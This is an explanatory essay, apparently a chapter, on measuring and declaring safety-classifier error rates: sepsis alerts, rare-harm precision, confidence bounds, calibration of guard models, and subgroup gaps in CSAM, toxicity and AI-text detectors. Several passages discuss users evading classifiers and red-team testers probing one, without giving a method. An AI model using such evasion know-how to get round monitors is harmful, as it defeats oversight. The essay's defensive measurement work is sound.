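Hospitals have already faced much the same problem. Epic Systems, an American health-records company, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, and a patient with an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

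Much of the gap probably came from differences in how sepsis and its onset were defined, rather than from differences between patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Timing also made a large difference in a later Michigan study. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, but only 62% of the time when they used data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

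The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital paused them. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker.

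Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the scenario in the Michigan study lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves each hospital to find out whether the advertised figure applies to it. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses an international consensus definition of sepsis.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUROC was much better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each site had tuned the model on its own records, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed far more cases than it expected.

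The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't produce a reliable score in that hour without one. These patients were 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there in advance. Reported error rates for a safety classifier that skips images or very long conversations need the same correction.

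The comparison with safety classifiers has a limit: patients don't alter their symptoms to avoid an alert.

### The case for monitoring instead

Critics of requiring a declared test population can point out that nobody in 2018 could have sampled the patients of March 2020. Similarly, a chatbot company can't collect messages from future users, or replies from a model that doesn't exist yet. Launching the classifier also changes the population, because people can then try to evade it. On this view, a developer should put less effort into describing the test population and more into monitoring the classifier after launch. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* describes proposals to monitor medical AI after its release, much as regulators monitor drugs, because a model's performance can decline over time even if the model doesn't change.

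This argument is right about what testing can't do. Monitoring may also come to require less effort. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes separate models that try to predict when a classifier is wrong, including on kinds of data they weren't trained on. The most consistent method was 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the classifier is always right, but the benefit generally shrank as the classifier improved.

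Monitoring can miss people who evade a classifier, because their messages are never flagged. Reviewers could label random messages instead, but where 0.55% of messages are harassment, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 11 harassing ones. If recall fell from 90% to 70%, the expected number of misses in that sample would rise from about one to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A classifier can also influence the labels used to evaluate it. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that later count towards a sepsis label, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Moderators who see a high score before judging a message may be influenced in the same way.

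Monitoring also needs a baseline, which the declared population supplies. A rise from 9% to 21% in the share of patients with alerts can be recognized only if someone recorded the 9%. Monitoring then shows when the declared population no longer describes the people and content the classifier is scoring.

### What a declaration can still state

A developer can't promise that future users will resemble past ones, but can describe exactly what was in the test. The first thing to record is the sampling frame, meaning the full set of messages from which the developer drew the test cases, with its dates, languages, formats and monitored models. The next is what the developer left out, and how much of the traffic that represents. An invented example might read:

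> Recall was 88% on 500 harmful English and German messages, drawn from chats with version 4 of the assistant between March and May 2026. We excluded images and conversations of more than 50 messages, which together make up 12% of traffic. In June 2026, five testers spent 20 hours each trying to evade the classifier and could see whether each message was flagged. Recall on their messages was 61%. These figures expire on 31 December 2026.

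The expiry date for the error figures is partly a matter of judgement. A developer can test the classifier on older and newer traffic to see how quickly its errors change, and should choose an earlier date where people are trying to evade it. After that date, nobody should cite the figures as current without a new test. Old versions otherwise stay in use for years. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's original sepsis model, almost three years after its replacement came out.

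Some changes should prompt a new test before the expiry date. The declaration can list them in advance, with a number where possible:

| Sign | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| The share of messages flagged doubles or halves | The mix of cases, or users' behaviour |
| Reviewers or appeals overturn many more flags than before | The mix of cases, or the meaning of the content |
| An untested language or format exceeds a stated share of traffic | The mix of cases |
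| The company edits its policy, or a local rule changes | The meaning of the content |
| The company replaces the monitored model | The style and content of replies |
| Someone publishes a new way to evade the classifier | Users' behaviour |

None of these signs proves that the error rates have become worse. Flags might double because the classifier has correctly detected a wave of abuse, and an unchanged flag rate can hide a rise in false alarms that offsets a fall in recall. The operator therefore needs newly labelled messages, including some that the classifier didn't flag, before deciding whether the old error rates still apply.

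## How tightly error rates and confidence can be stated

Even with newly labelled messages from the right population, a measured error rate is only an estimate, and for rare harms a small mistake in it can completely change the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot company scores 10 million conversations to find users who are planning to kill someone, and 100 of the conversations (one in 100,000) involve such a user. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of those conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is only about 0.9%.

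### Precision when harm is rare

Precision depends on recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and the base rate (π):

precision = rπ ÷ [rπ + f(1 − π)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all conversations that are both dangerous and flagged, here 0.9 × 0.00001. The bottom adds the share that are harmless and flagged, 0.001 × 0.99999, which is more than a hundred times larger. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision changes with the base rate as follows:

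| Base rate | Dangerous conversations in 10 million | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is dangerous by r/f, which is 900 in the example. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so the flag only raises them to about 1 to 111. If they started at 1 to 99, the same flag would raise them to about 9 to 1, and most people would be comfortable acting on that.

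Better recall would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 100 dangerous conversations would still have a precision of 1%. For half of the classifier's flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million harmless conversations.

### What a test with no false positives can show

Before launch, the company has to estimate the false positive rate from a test. Suppose it runs the classifier on 3,000 harmless conversations and gets no flags at all. If the true rate is f and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%. For a test of n cases:

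(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

f ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − f) is very close to −f when f is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is the false positive rate in the example. The company could therefore truthfully report a test with no errors and then get 111 false alarms for every correct flag.

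To show that at least half of its flags will be correct, the company would need about 333,000 harmless test cases with no false positives. A single false positive would weaken the result by raising the upper limit on the false positive rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of harmless cases. Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier produced no false positives in its test, but how reassuring that is also depends on how many harmless exchanges the test included.

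The false positive rate is much easier to bound after launch, because the company can count its flags without labeling any conversations, and there can't be more false positives than flags. If the classifier flags 10,090 of 10 million conversations and dangerous ones are known to be very rare, the false positive rate is at most about 0.101%.

### Why recall is the hardest figure to bound

The company can measure recall only on dangerous conversations, and it has very few of them. Suppose it has 20 and the classifier flags 18. The simplest textbook interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives a recall between 77% and 103%. If the classifier flags all 20, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 cases are enough to determine recall exactly.

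The Wilson interval works much better for small counts. It includes every true rate that would be reasonably compatible with the observed one, and its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The measured recall in each row below is 90%:

| Dangerous cases flagged | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
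| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports recall from small counts. It covers an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and an automated check for the agent's mistakes. In one batch of conversations, people identified nine recurring faults and the check caught two, a recall of 22% with a Wilson interval from 6% to 55%. In a later batch, the check caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 13% on recall in that batch, and the Wilson interval, which allows for error on both sides, gives 14%.

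Collecting more dangerous cases from real traffic is very slow, because the company would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find one. Reading only the conversations that the classifier didn't flag isn't much better. If reviewers read 10,000 of those and found nothing dangerous, then by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged conversations, or about 3,000, could still be dangerous. Since the classifier caught 90, its recall could be as low as 3%. If reviewers read 300,000 and still found nothing, the lower limit would rise only to about 47%.

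A company can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Each day Pinterest draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the platform's safety models. A language model labels the sample. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, adding the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size.

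Sampling by risk score can make the interval wider if it favors high scores too heavily. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. But when the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, so that risky items dominated the sample, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few items with a tiny chance of selection had still entered the sample, and their very large weights dominated the estimate. This matters for recall because a classifier gives low scores to the dangerous conversations it misses. A company that uses the classifier's own score to pick conversations will rarely draw them, so it should use a different model's score and give every conversation some minimum chance of selection.

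Developers can write a thousand dangerous test conversations themselves to get a narrow confidence interval for recall, but that interval describes recall only on conversations that developers write.

### How errors distort a reported rate of harm

Companies and researchers also use classifiers to report how common a harm is. The share of conversations a classifier flags is

reported rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

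In the example, the reported rate is 0.1009%, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.001%. When dangerous conversations are common, the reported rate is usually too low, because missed cases outnumber false alarms. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two errors cancel out when about 1% of conversations are dangerous.

Classifier errors distort trends even more than levels. If the number of dangerous conversations doubled from 100 to 200, the classifier would flag about 90 more, on top of 10,090. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100, so nobody would notice the increase. But a change in slang that raised the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would add 1,000 flags, about the same number that 1,100 extra dangerous conversations would add. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect for this reason. Pinterest labels the same items again and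 sends the most influential ones to experts before it accepts that a rise is real.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the equation for the reported rate can be turned round to recover the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied this correction to a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in AI agent add-ons called skills. The scanner flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills with known answers, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones, a recall of 82.5%, and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones, or 5.8%. The corrected rate is (0.261 − 0.058) ÷ (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%. It is only 0.4 percentage points higher because the missed weaknesses and false alarms almost cancelled each other out.

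The correction works much less well for the 10 million conversations. With the exact error rates, it returns the true rate of 0.001%, or 100 dangerous conversations. But if the false positive rate is 0.10% and the company believes it is 0.09%, the corrected figure is about 1,200, twelve times the true number. If the company believes the rate is 0.11%, the corrected figure is about minus 1,000.

Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate:

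variance ≈ [Var(reported rate) + π² Var(r) + (1 − π)² Var(f)] ÷ (r − f)²

When harm is rare, π² is close to zero and (1 − π)² is close to one, so uncertainty about recall has almost no effect on the result, while nearly all the uncertainty about false positives carries through. A company therefore needs very many verified harmless cases. Even with a million of them and a measured false positive rate of 0.1%, the 95% interval would run from about 0.094% to 0.106%. The corrected number of dangerous conversations could then range from zero to nearly 800.

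Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when labelling errors are large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. In the example, the false positive rate is 99% of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed but unreliable.

Here it makes more sense to read the flagged conversations. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the 10,090 would find about nine dangerous ones. The Wilson interval for nine in 1,000 is 0.5% to 1.7%, or 48 to 172 dangerous conversations among all those flagged. The company would still have to divide by recall, which it knows poorly, but it would no longer have to subtract two nearly equal numbers.

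Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the classifier's average result and subtracts its average mistake on a randomly chosen, human-labelled subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with the Rogan–Gladen correction on data from a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used human labels for 10% of the comparisons and had language models judge the rest. The tuned version gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is close to useless. However, the judges were weak, and the paper's simulations only covered outcomes that occur in 10% to 90% of cases, so the size of the advantage for very rare harms is unknown.

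### When the correction fails

When a classifier is only slightly better than guessing, r − f is small, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a shortcut that makes this worse, in which a developer measures a judge model's error rates on one chatbot's answers and reuses them to correct the results for another chatbot.

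In Fiedler's test, two chatbots (Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5) answered exam questions and another model judged whether each answer was right. On biology questions, the difference between the judge's two rates (r − f) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero, so the judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers. A comparison corrected with the same error rates for both chatbots can favour the wrong one with high apparent confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. In the simulations, correcting with reused error rates sometimes gave results further from the truth than not correcting at all. Anyone comparing the safety of two chatbots should therefore measure the judge's errors on each.

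If a reported rate is below the classifier's false positive rate, correcting it for errors gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. The model's measured false positive rate was 3.2%, and the researchers replaced any negative corrected rate with zero. A corrected rate of zero therefore means only that the classifier couldn't distinguish the real rate from its own errors. The 3.2% came from just 94 pairs, and the researchers had to assume that it also held for comparisons between two human reviewers, which their test didn't include.

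The coffee-ordering agent is the extreme case. In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the automated check marked none of the 100 conversations as failures. When the reported rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the error rates are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reader who sees only the 0% cannot put any limit on the true rate.

A result of zero flags can limit the true error rate if the check's recall is known. If the check were known to catch exactly 20% of faulty conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would put the flag rate below 3% and the true rate of faulty conversations below 15%. There is no such limit if recall could be zero, and here it probably was. The researchers found that the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so a dashboard would have shown no failures for as long as the software ran.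 The judge model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check didn't use them.

If such a check does report something, the true rate may be several times the reported one. For a reported rate of 10%, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true rate between 29% and 56%, using a recall of 18% to 22% and a false positive rate of 0% to 5%. They call this an illustration, since they never measured the false positive rate and their recall is for recurring faults, while the formula requires recall for individual conversations.

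### Confidence in a rate and confidence in one case

A 95% confidence interval for a false positive rate means that if the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. The interval does not measure the probability that a particular user is dangerous. In the example, even if the company knew its false positive rate to four decimal places, a flagged user would still have a 99.1% chance of being harmless.

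Confidence in one case comes from the classifier's score, and only if the score is calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

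In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Calibration was poor, and even the lowest average error was 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for replies. Most models were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard classified prompts designed to get round safeguards well, scoring 92.8% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but its calibration error on them was 34.9 points.

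Two studies from September 2026 show some progress. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including their own new model, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". Average calibration error ran from 8.75 points for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8 for the worst model. WildGuard averaged 10.9 points, better than either of its 2024 averages. Since the model was the same, the improvement probably comes from the choice of test data. WildGuard's error on individual datasets ranged from 2 to 24 points, so a single average is a poor guide to the error a new customer will see.

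Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fixed number. With a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and takes very little computation. It doesn't change any verdict or the order of the scores, so it can't make a classifier more accurate. All six were fairly small open models, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

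### What a good calibration figure can hide

Low calibration error does not guarantee accuracy. Among the models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B was off by only 3 points on harmful items but by 73 on harmless ones, most of which it flagged. A classifier that gave all 10 million conversations a score of 0.00001 would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify anyone.

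Rare harms make the average misleading in another way. Suppose the company's classifier is 99% confident in each of its 10,090 flags and almost certain, correctly, that the other conversations are harmless. Only 0.9% of the flags are right, so confidence is off by about 98 points for the conversations the company acts on. But flags are 0.1% of all conversations, so the calibration error for the whole set is about 0.1 points, which looks very good. A declaration should report calibration separately for scores above the threshold. Lek and colleagues also count errors made with more than 90% confidence, which is useful for the same reason.

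Calibration also depends on the base rate. Hu's test items were about half harmful, and LLaDA-Guard's conversion from score to probability assumes that safe and unsafe cases are equally common. On such data, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the dangerous and harmless ones otherwise look as they did in the test, the same score means odds of 9 to 99,999, or a probability of 0.009%. Even a score of 0.999 would mean a probability of only about 1%. A developer who knows the new base rate can adjust the scores with simple arithmetic, but few operators know how rare their worst cases are.

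### Sending uncertain cases to people

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the decision to a person. People usually describe the result by how many decisions the classifier keeps and how often those are wrong. Hu found that removing the least confident cases lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, though by very different amounts.

A classifier that abstains when it is likely to be wrong needs scores that rank likely mistakes below likely successes. Scores can do this even when their values are wrong. In *CorrectGuard*, confidence estimates on unfamiliar datasets were off by at least 20 points on average but still ranked decisions usefully. The three guards in the study were wrong in 33% to 44% of cases overall. The researchers could hold the error rate to 10% by keeping only the 24% to 36% of decisions most likely to be correct, or to 15% by keeping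 38% to 52%. An operator should therefore choose the cut-off from errors observed on labelled cases and shouldn't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 10% risk.

Those percentages would be unworkable for the company with 10 million conversations. If the classifier's decision stood for 36% of them, people would have to read the other 6.4 million. The company can realistically review only the flags and perhaps a narrow band of scores below them. At five minutes each, the 10,090 flags alone take about 840 hours to read, or more than nine hours for each dangerous conversation found.

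Reviewers also make mistakes, and the base rate affects their precision too. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless conversations in the queue, they confirm 100 harmless users and at most 90 dangerous ones. The actual error rate could be higher than 1%. On Pinterest's test sets, a single reviewer had a false positive rate of at least 1.9% in one policy area and 1.3% in another, since a majority vote of three trained reviewers lowered the rate by that many percentage points. Human review can raise precision from 0.9% to near 50%, which may still be too low for a report to the police.

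### The charge of false precision

Some people object that these intervals give a false impression of rigour. An upper limit of 0.1% looks scientific, but it depends on someone's judgment of what counted as dangerous, and next year's users will be different. If the labels are doubtful or the population has changed, the real uncertainty could be many times larger than the interval. They think it would be more honest to call the classifier's errors "rare" than to give a precise figure.

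Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily changes in Pinterest's figures come less from sampling error than from shifts in topic and inconsistent decisions about ambiguous content. They write that when the quality of decisions is the limit, a larger sample doesn't make the figure more convincing, and better instructions and more human checks are needed. In a coffee-ordering study by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently labeled the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, so the measured defect rate was 19% or 11%, depending on who labeled the conversations. A confidence interval calculated from one person's labels doesn't include that disagreement.

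Calling errors "rare" hides doubts about the labels and about changes in the population, and it also hides the size of the test. A statistical limit shows how much uncertainty would remain even if the labels were perfect and the population never changed. If the test is too small under those assumptions, better labels won't help. For example, a company with 3,000 harmless test cases can't show that most of its flags will be correct.

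The limit holds only under conditions that the company can state. The test cases must be a random sample from the declared population, and the labels must be correct under a written rule. The company must also have fixed the classifier's version and threshold before seeing the results. If it raised the threshold until the last false positive disappeared, the zero results from that choice and the rule of three doesn't apply. The cases must also be independent. If the 3,000 conversations are ten small variations on each of 300 scripts, and the classifier treats all variations of a script alike, n is 300 and the upper limit is 1%.

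When a condition is doubtful, the company can often calculate how much it affects the error rate. It can calculate the rate separately with each annotator's labels and publish each result, or count every disputed case against the classifier. A declaration of the false positive rate might read: "With its threshold fixed in advance, the classifier flagged none of 3,000 independent harmless conversations from May 2026. If the labels are correct, the false positive rate for that month's traffic was below 0.1% at 95% confidence. We left out 12 further conversations because annotators disagreed about them. The classifier flagged four of these." A reader who counts those four as harmless can calculate a false positive rate of at least 0.13%, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.3%.

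## Whether subgroup errors must be equal or only reported

A classifier can meet a strict overall error limit and still fail one group of people badly, because a small group has little effect on the total. OpenAI's image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the best-documented current case. OpenAI (2026) published its model card on 16 November, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first published for a CSAM classifier. ROOST builds open-source safety tools, one of which connects to the classifier.

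### The card and its group results

The classifier has a main signal for CSAM and another for whether an image may be AI-generated. In the card, OpenAI defines its categories, reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and describes additional internal signals for severe subcategories. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting hub, made it possible to train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

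OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on images held out from training, and online, on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI explains in the card that precision can look very different in the two settings. The lower base rate among ordinary uploads would be enough to cause the difference. Outside companies also tried the classifier. One of them, invideo AI, told OpenAI that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America.

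The card reports performance by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal missed about 38.7% of the CSAM-positive images tagged as Black, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other reported racial groups, so its miss rate was roughly two and a half to four times as high. ROOST notes that performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hadn't yet tested video.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should investigate the causes and show improvement. They write that, if the test set is representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar biases, but nobody can check because the developers of those classifiers publish no cards. François, one of the five authors, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch. This is a reason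 to read the praise with some care, although they also state the gap plainly and ask for more than disclosure.

### How many images are behind a percentage

Rodriguez and colleagues discuss the gap in percentages without giving the number of images behind them, which greatly affects how precise those percentages are. Suppose, for illustration, that the test set had 31 positive images tagged as Black and the classifier flagged 19. Recall would be 61.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 44% to 76%. If it flagged 190 of 310, recall would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 56% to 67%.

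The comparison group's rate is also uncertain. Suppose the classifier flagged 49 of 58 images in that group (84.5%). The gap between 49 of 58 and 19 of 31 is 23 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 42 points. With ten times as many images in both groups, the interval runs from about 17 to 29. A developer checking a year later whether retraining had halved the gap could tell with the larger test, but probably not with the smaller one.

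Even the smaller test would be fairly good evidence that some gap exists. If true recall were 85%, a classifier would flag 19 or fewer of 31 images about once in 900 tests. The chance of seeing a result this low in at least one of ten groups would be about one in 90. A small sample therefore doesn't justify ignoring a gap this large, though it does make the gap's exact size uncertain.

Publishing the counts takes a developer almost no extra work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports one safety model's recall as 598 of 685 images, or 87.3%, from which readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 90%. When the image generator's "thinking" mode produced too few violating images to measure recall well, OpenAI reran the same prompts until it had 464 such images. Developers could make the same effort to collect more cases for a subgroup that has too few, although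 repeated prompts aren't fully independent.

### Identity terms, dialect and second-language writing

Group gaps in classifiers have a fairly long research history, and the causes differ from case to case.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a toxicity classifier trained on about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity and gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". The researchers added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words to the training data, then tested the classifier on about 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting different identity terms into the same templates. Error rates became more even across the terms,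 and overall accuracy didn't fall.

One of the measures they had introduced was unreliable. It mixed each group's comments with a sample of everyone's and calculated a single ranking score. In 2019 Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed that this score can hide bias when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. The original problem also recurred in OpenAI's moderation model. To reduce it, OpenAI added artificial examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful when the subject was "Latino" and safe when it was "black blanket". OpenAI says only that this reduced the bias "to some degree".

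With dialect, the errors began with the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues used a statistical tool to estimate which tweets in two widely used collections were in African American English. Human annotators had labelled those tweets offensive more often than others, and classifiers trained on the labels widened the difference. On one collection, the classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. In a separate experiment, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive.

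Later research on dialect has mostly confirmed that the labels need fixing. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for removing the bias during training had limited success, and that correcting the labels worked better. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer who reports that three annotators agreed should therefore also report who they were.

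Teachers have used scores from detectors of AI-written text, which aren't safety classifiers in the usual sense, to accuse students of cheating. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with only about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

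The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so the comparison alone doesn't show that second-language writing was the cause. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which lowered the average false positive rate to 11.6%, and simplify the American essays, which raised the rate to about 57%. Most of the detectors relied on how predictable the words were, and writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words.

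The gap that Liang and colleagues found was specific to particular detectors and could be removed. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), at the testing company ETS, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and found near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The training essays were the kind the detectors would later score, written by the same kinds of people.

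### When a gap shows that the score measures the wrong thing

An unequal error rate can mean that a classifier measures the right property less accurately for one group, perhaps because the training data had few images of darker-skinned people or the lighting was poor. It can also mean that the classifier measures something else. The AI-text detectors were partly measuring vocabulary, and the toxicity classifiers were partly measuring dialect. In both cases the overall accuracy looked fine, and comparing groups exposed the mistake. Group results are therefore useful even to someone with no interest in fairness, because they are an easy way to check whether a classifier is measuring something other than the intended property.

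Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three filters for sexual or otherwise offensive images on photographs that were all harmless. All three flagged women more often than men, and for one filter on one dataset the difference was 17.9 percentage points. Most of the wrongly flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as eating or playing sport. The filters flagged few men, and many of those had features associated with femininity. The filter with the 17.9-point difference made only one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people. The pixels that contributed most to the errors were often in women's faces. This filter had apparently learned to associate women with sexual content, so raising its threshold for everyone would not have removed that association.

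The filters also produced more false positives for people with lighter skin. A classifier that gives lower scores to all images of darker-skinned people will produce fewer false positives for them, but it will also miss more of the harmful images that show them. Leu and colleagues couldn't check the misses because they had no properly labelled set of explicit images. A reader who saw only their false positive rates might conclude that the filters favoured darker-skinned people, when the same scores could leave those people less protected. Developers should report recall and the false positive rate together for each group.

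Equal error rates can also mislead if the labels are biased. Suppose annotators wrongly label 30 of 100 harmless messages in a dialect as threats. A classifier trained on such labels flags those 30 and four of the other 70. Its measured false positive rate is 4 out of 70, or 5.7%, but its true rate is 34%. In the standard language, annotators mislabel five of 100 harmless messages, and the classifier flags those five and another five. The measured rate is almost the same, at 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, but the true rate is 10%. People who know the dialect need to check the labels before anybody tries to equalise error rates.

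### Three rates that cannot all match

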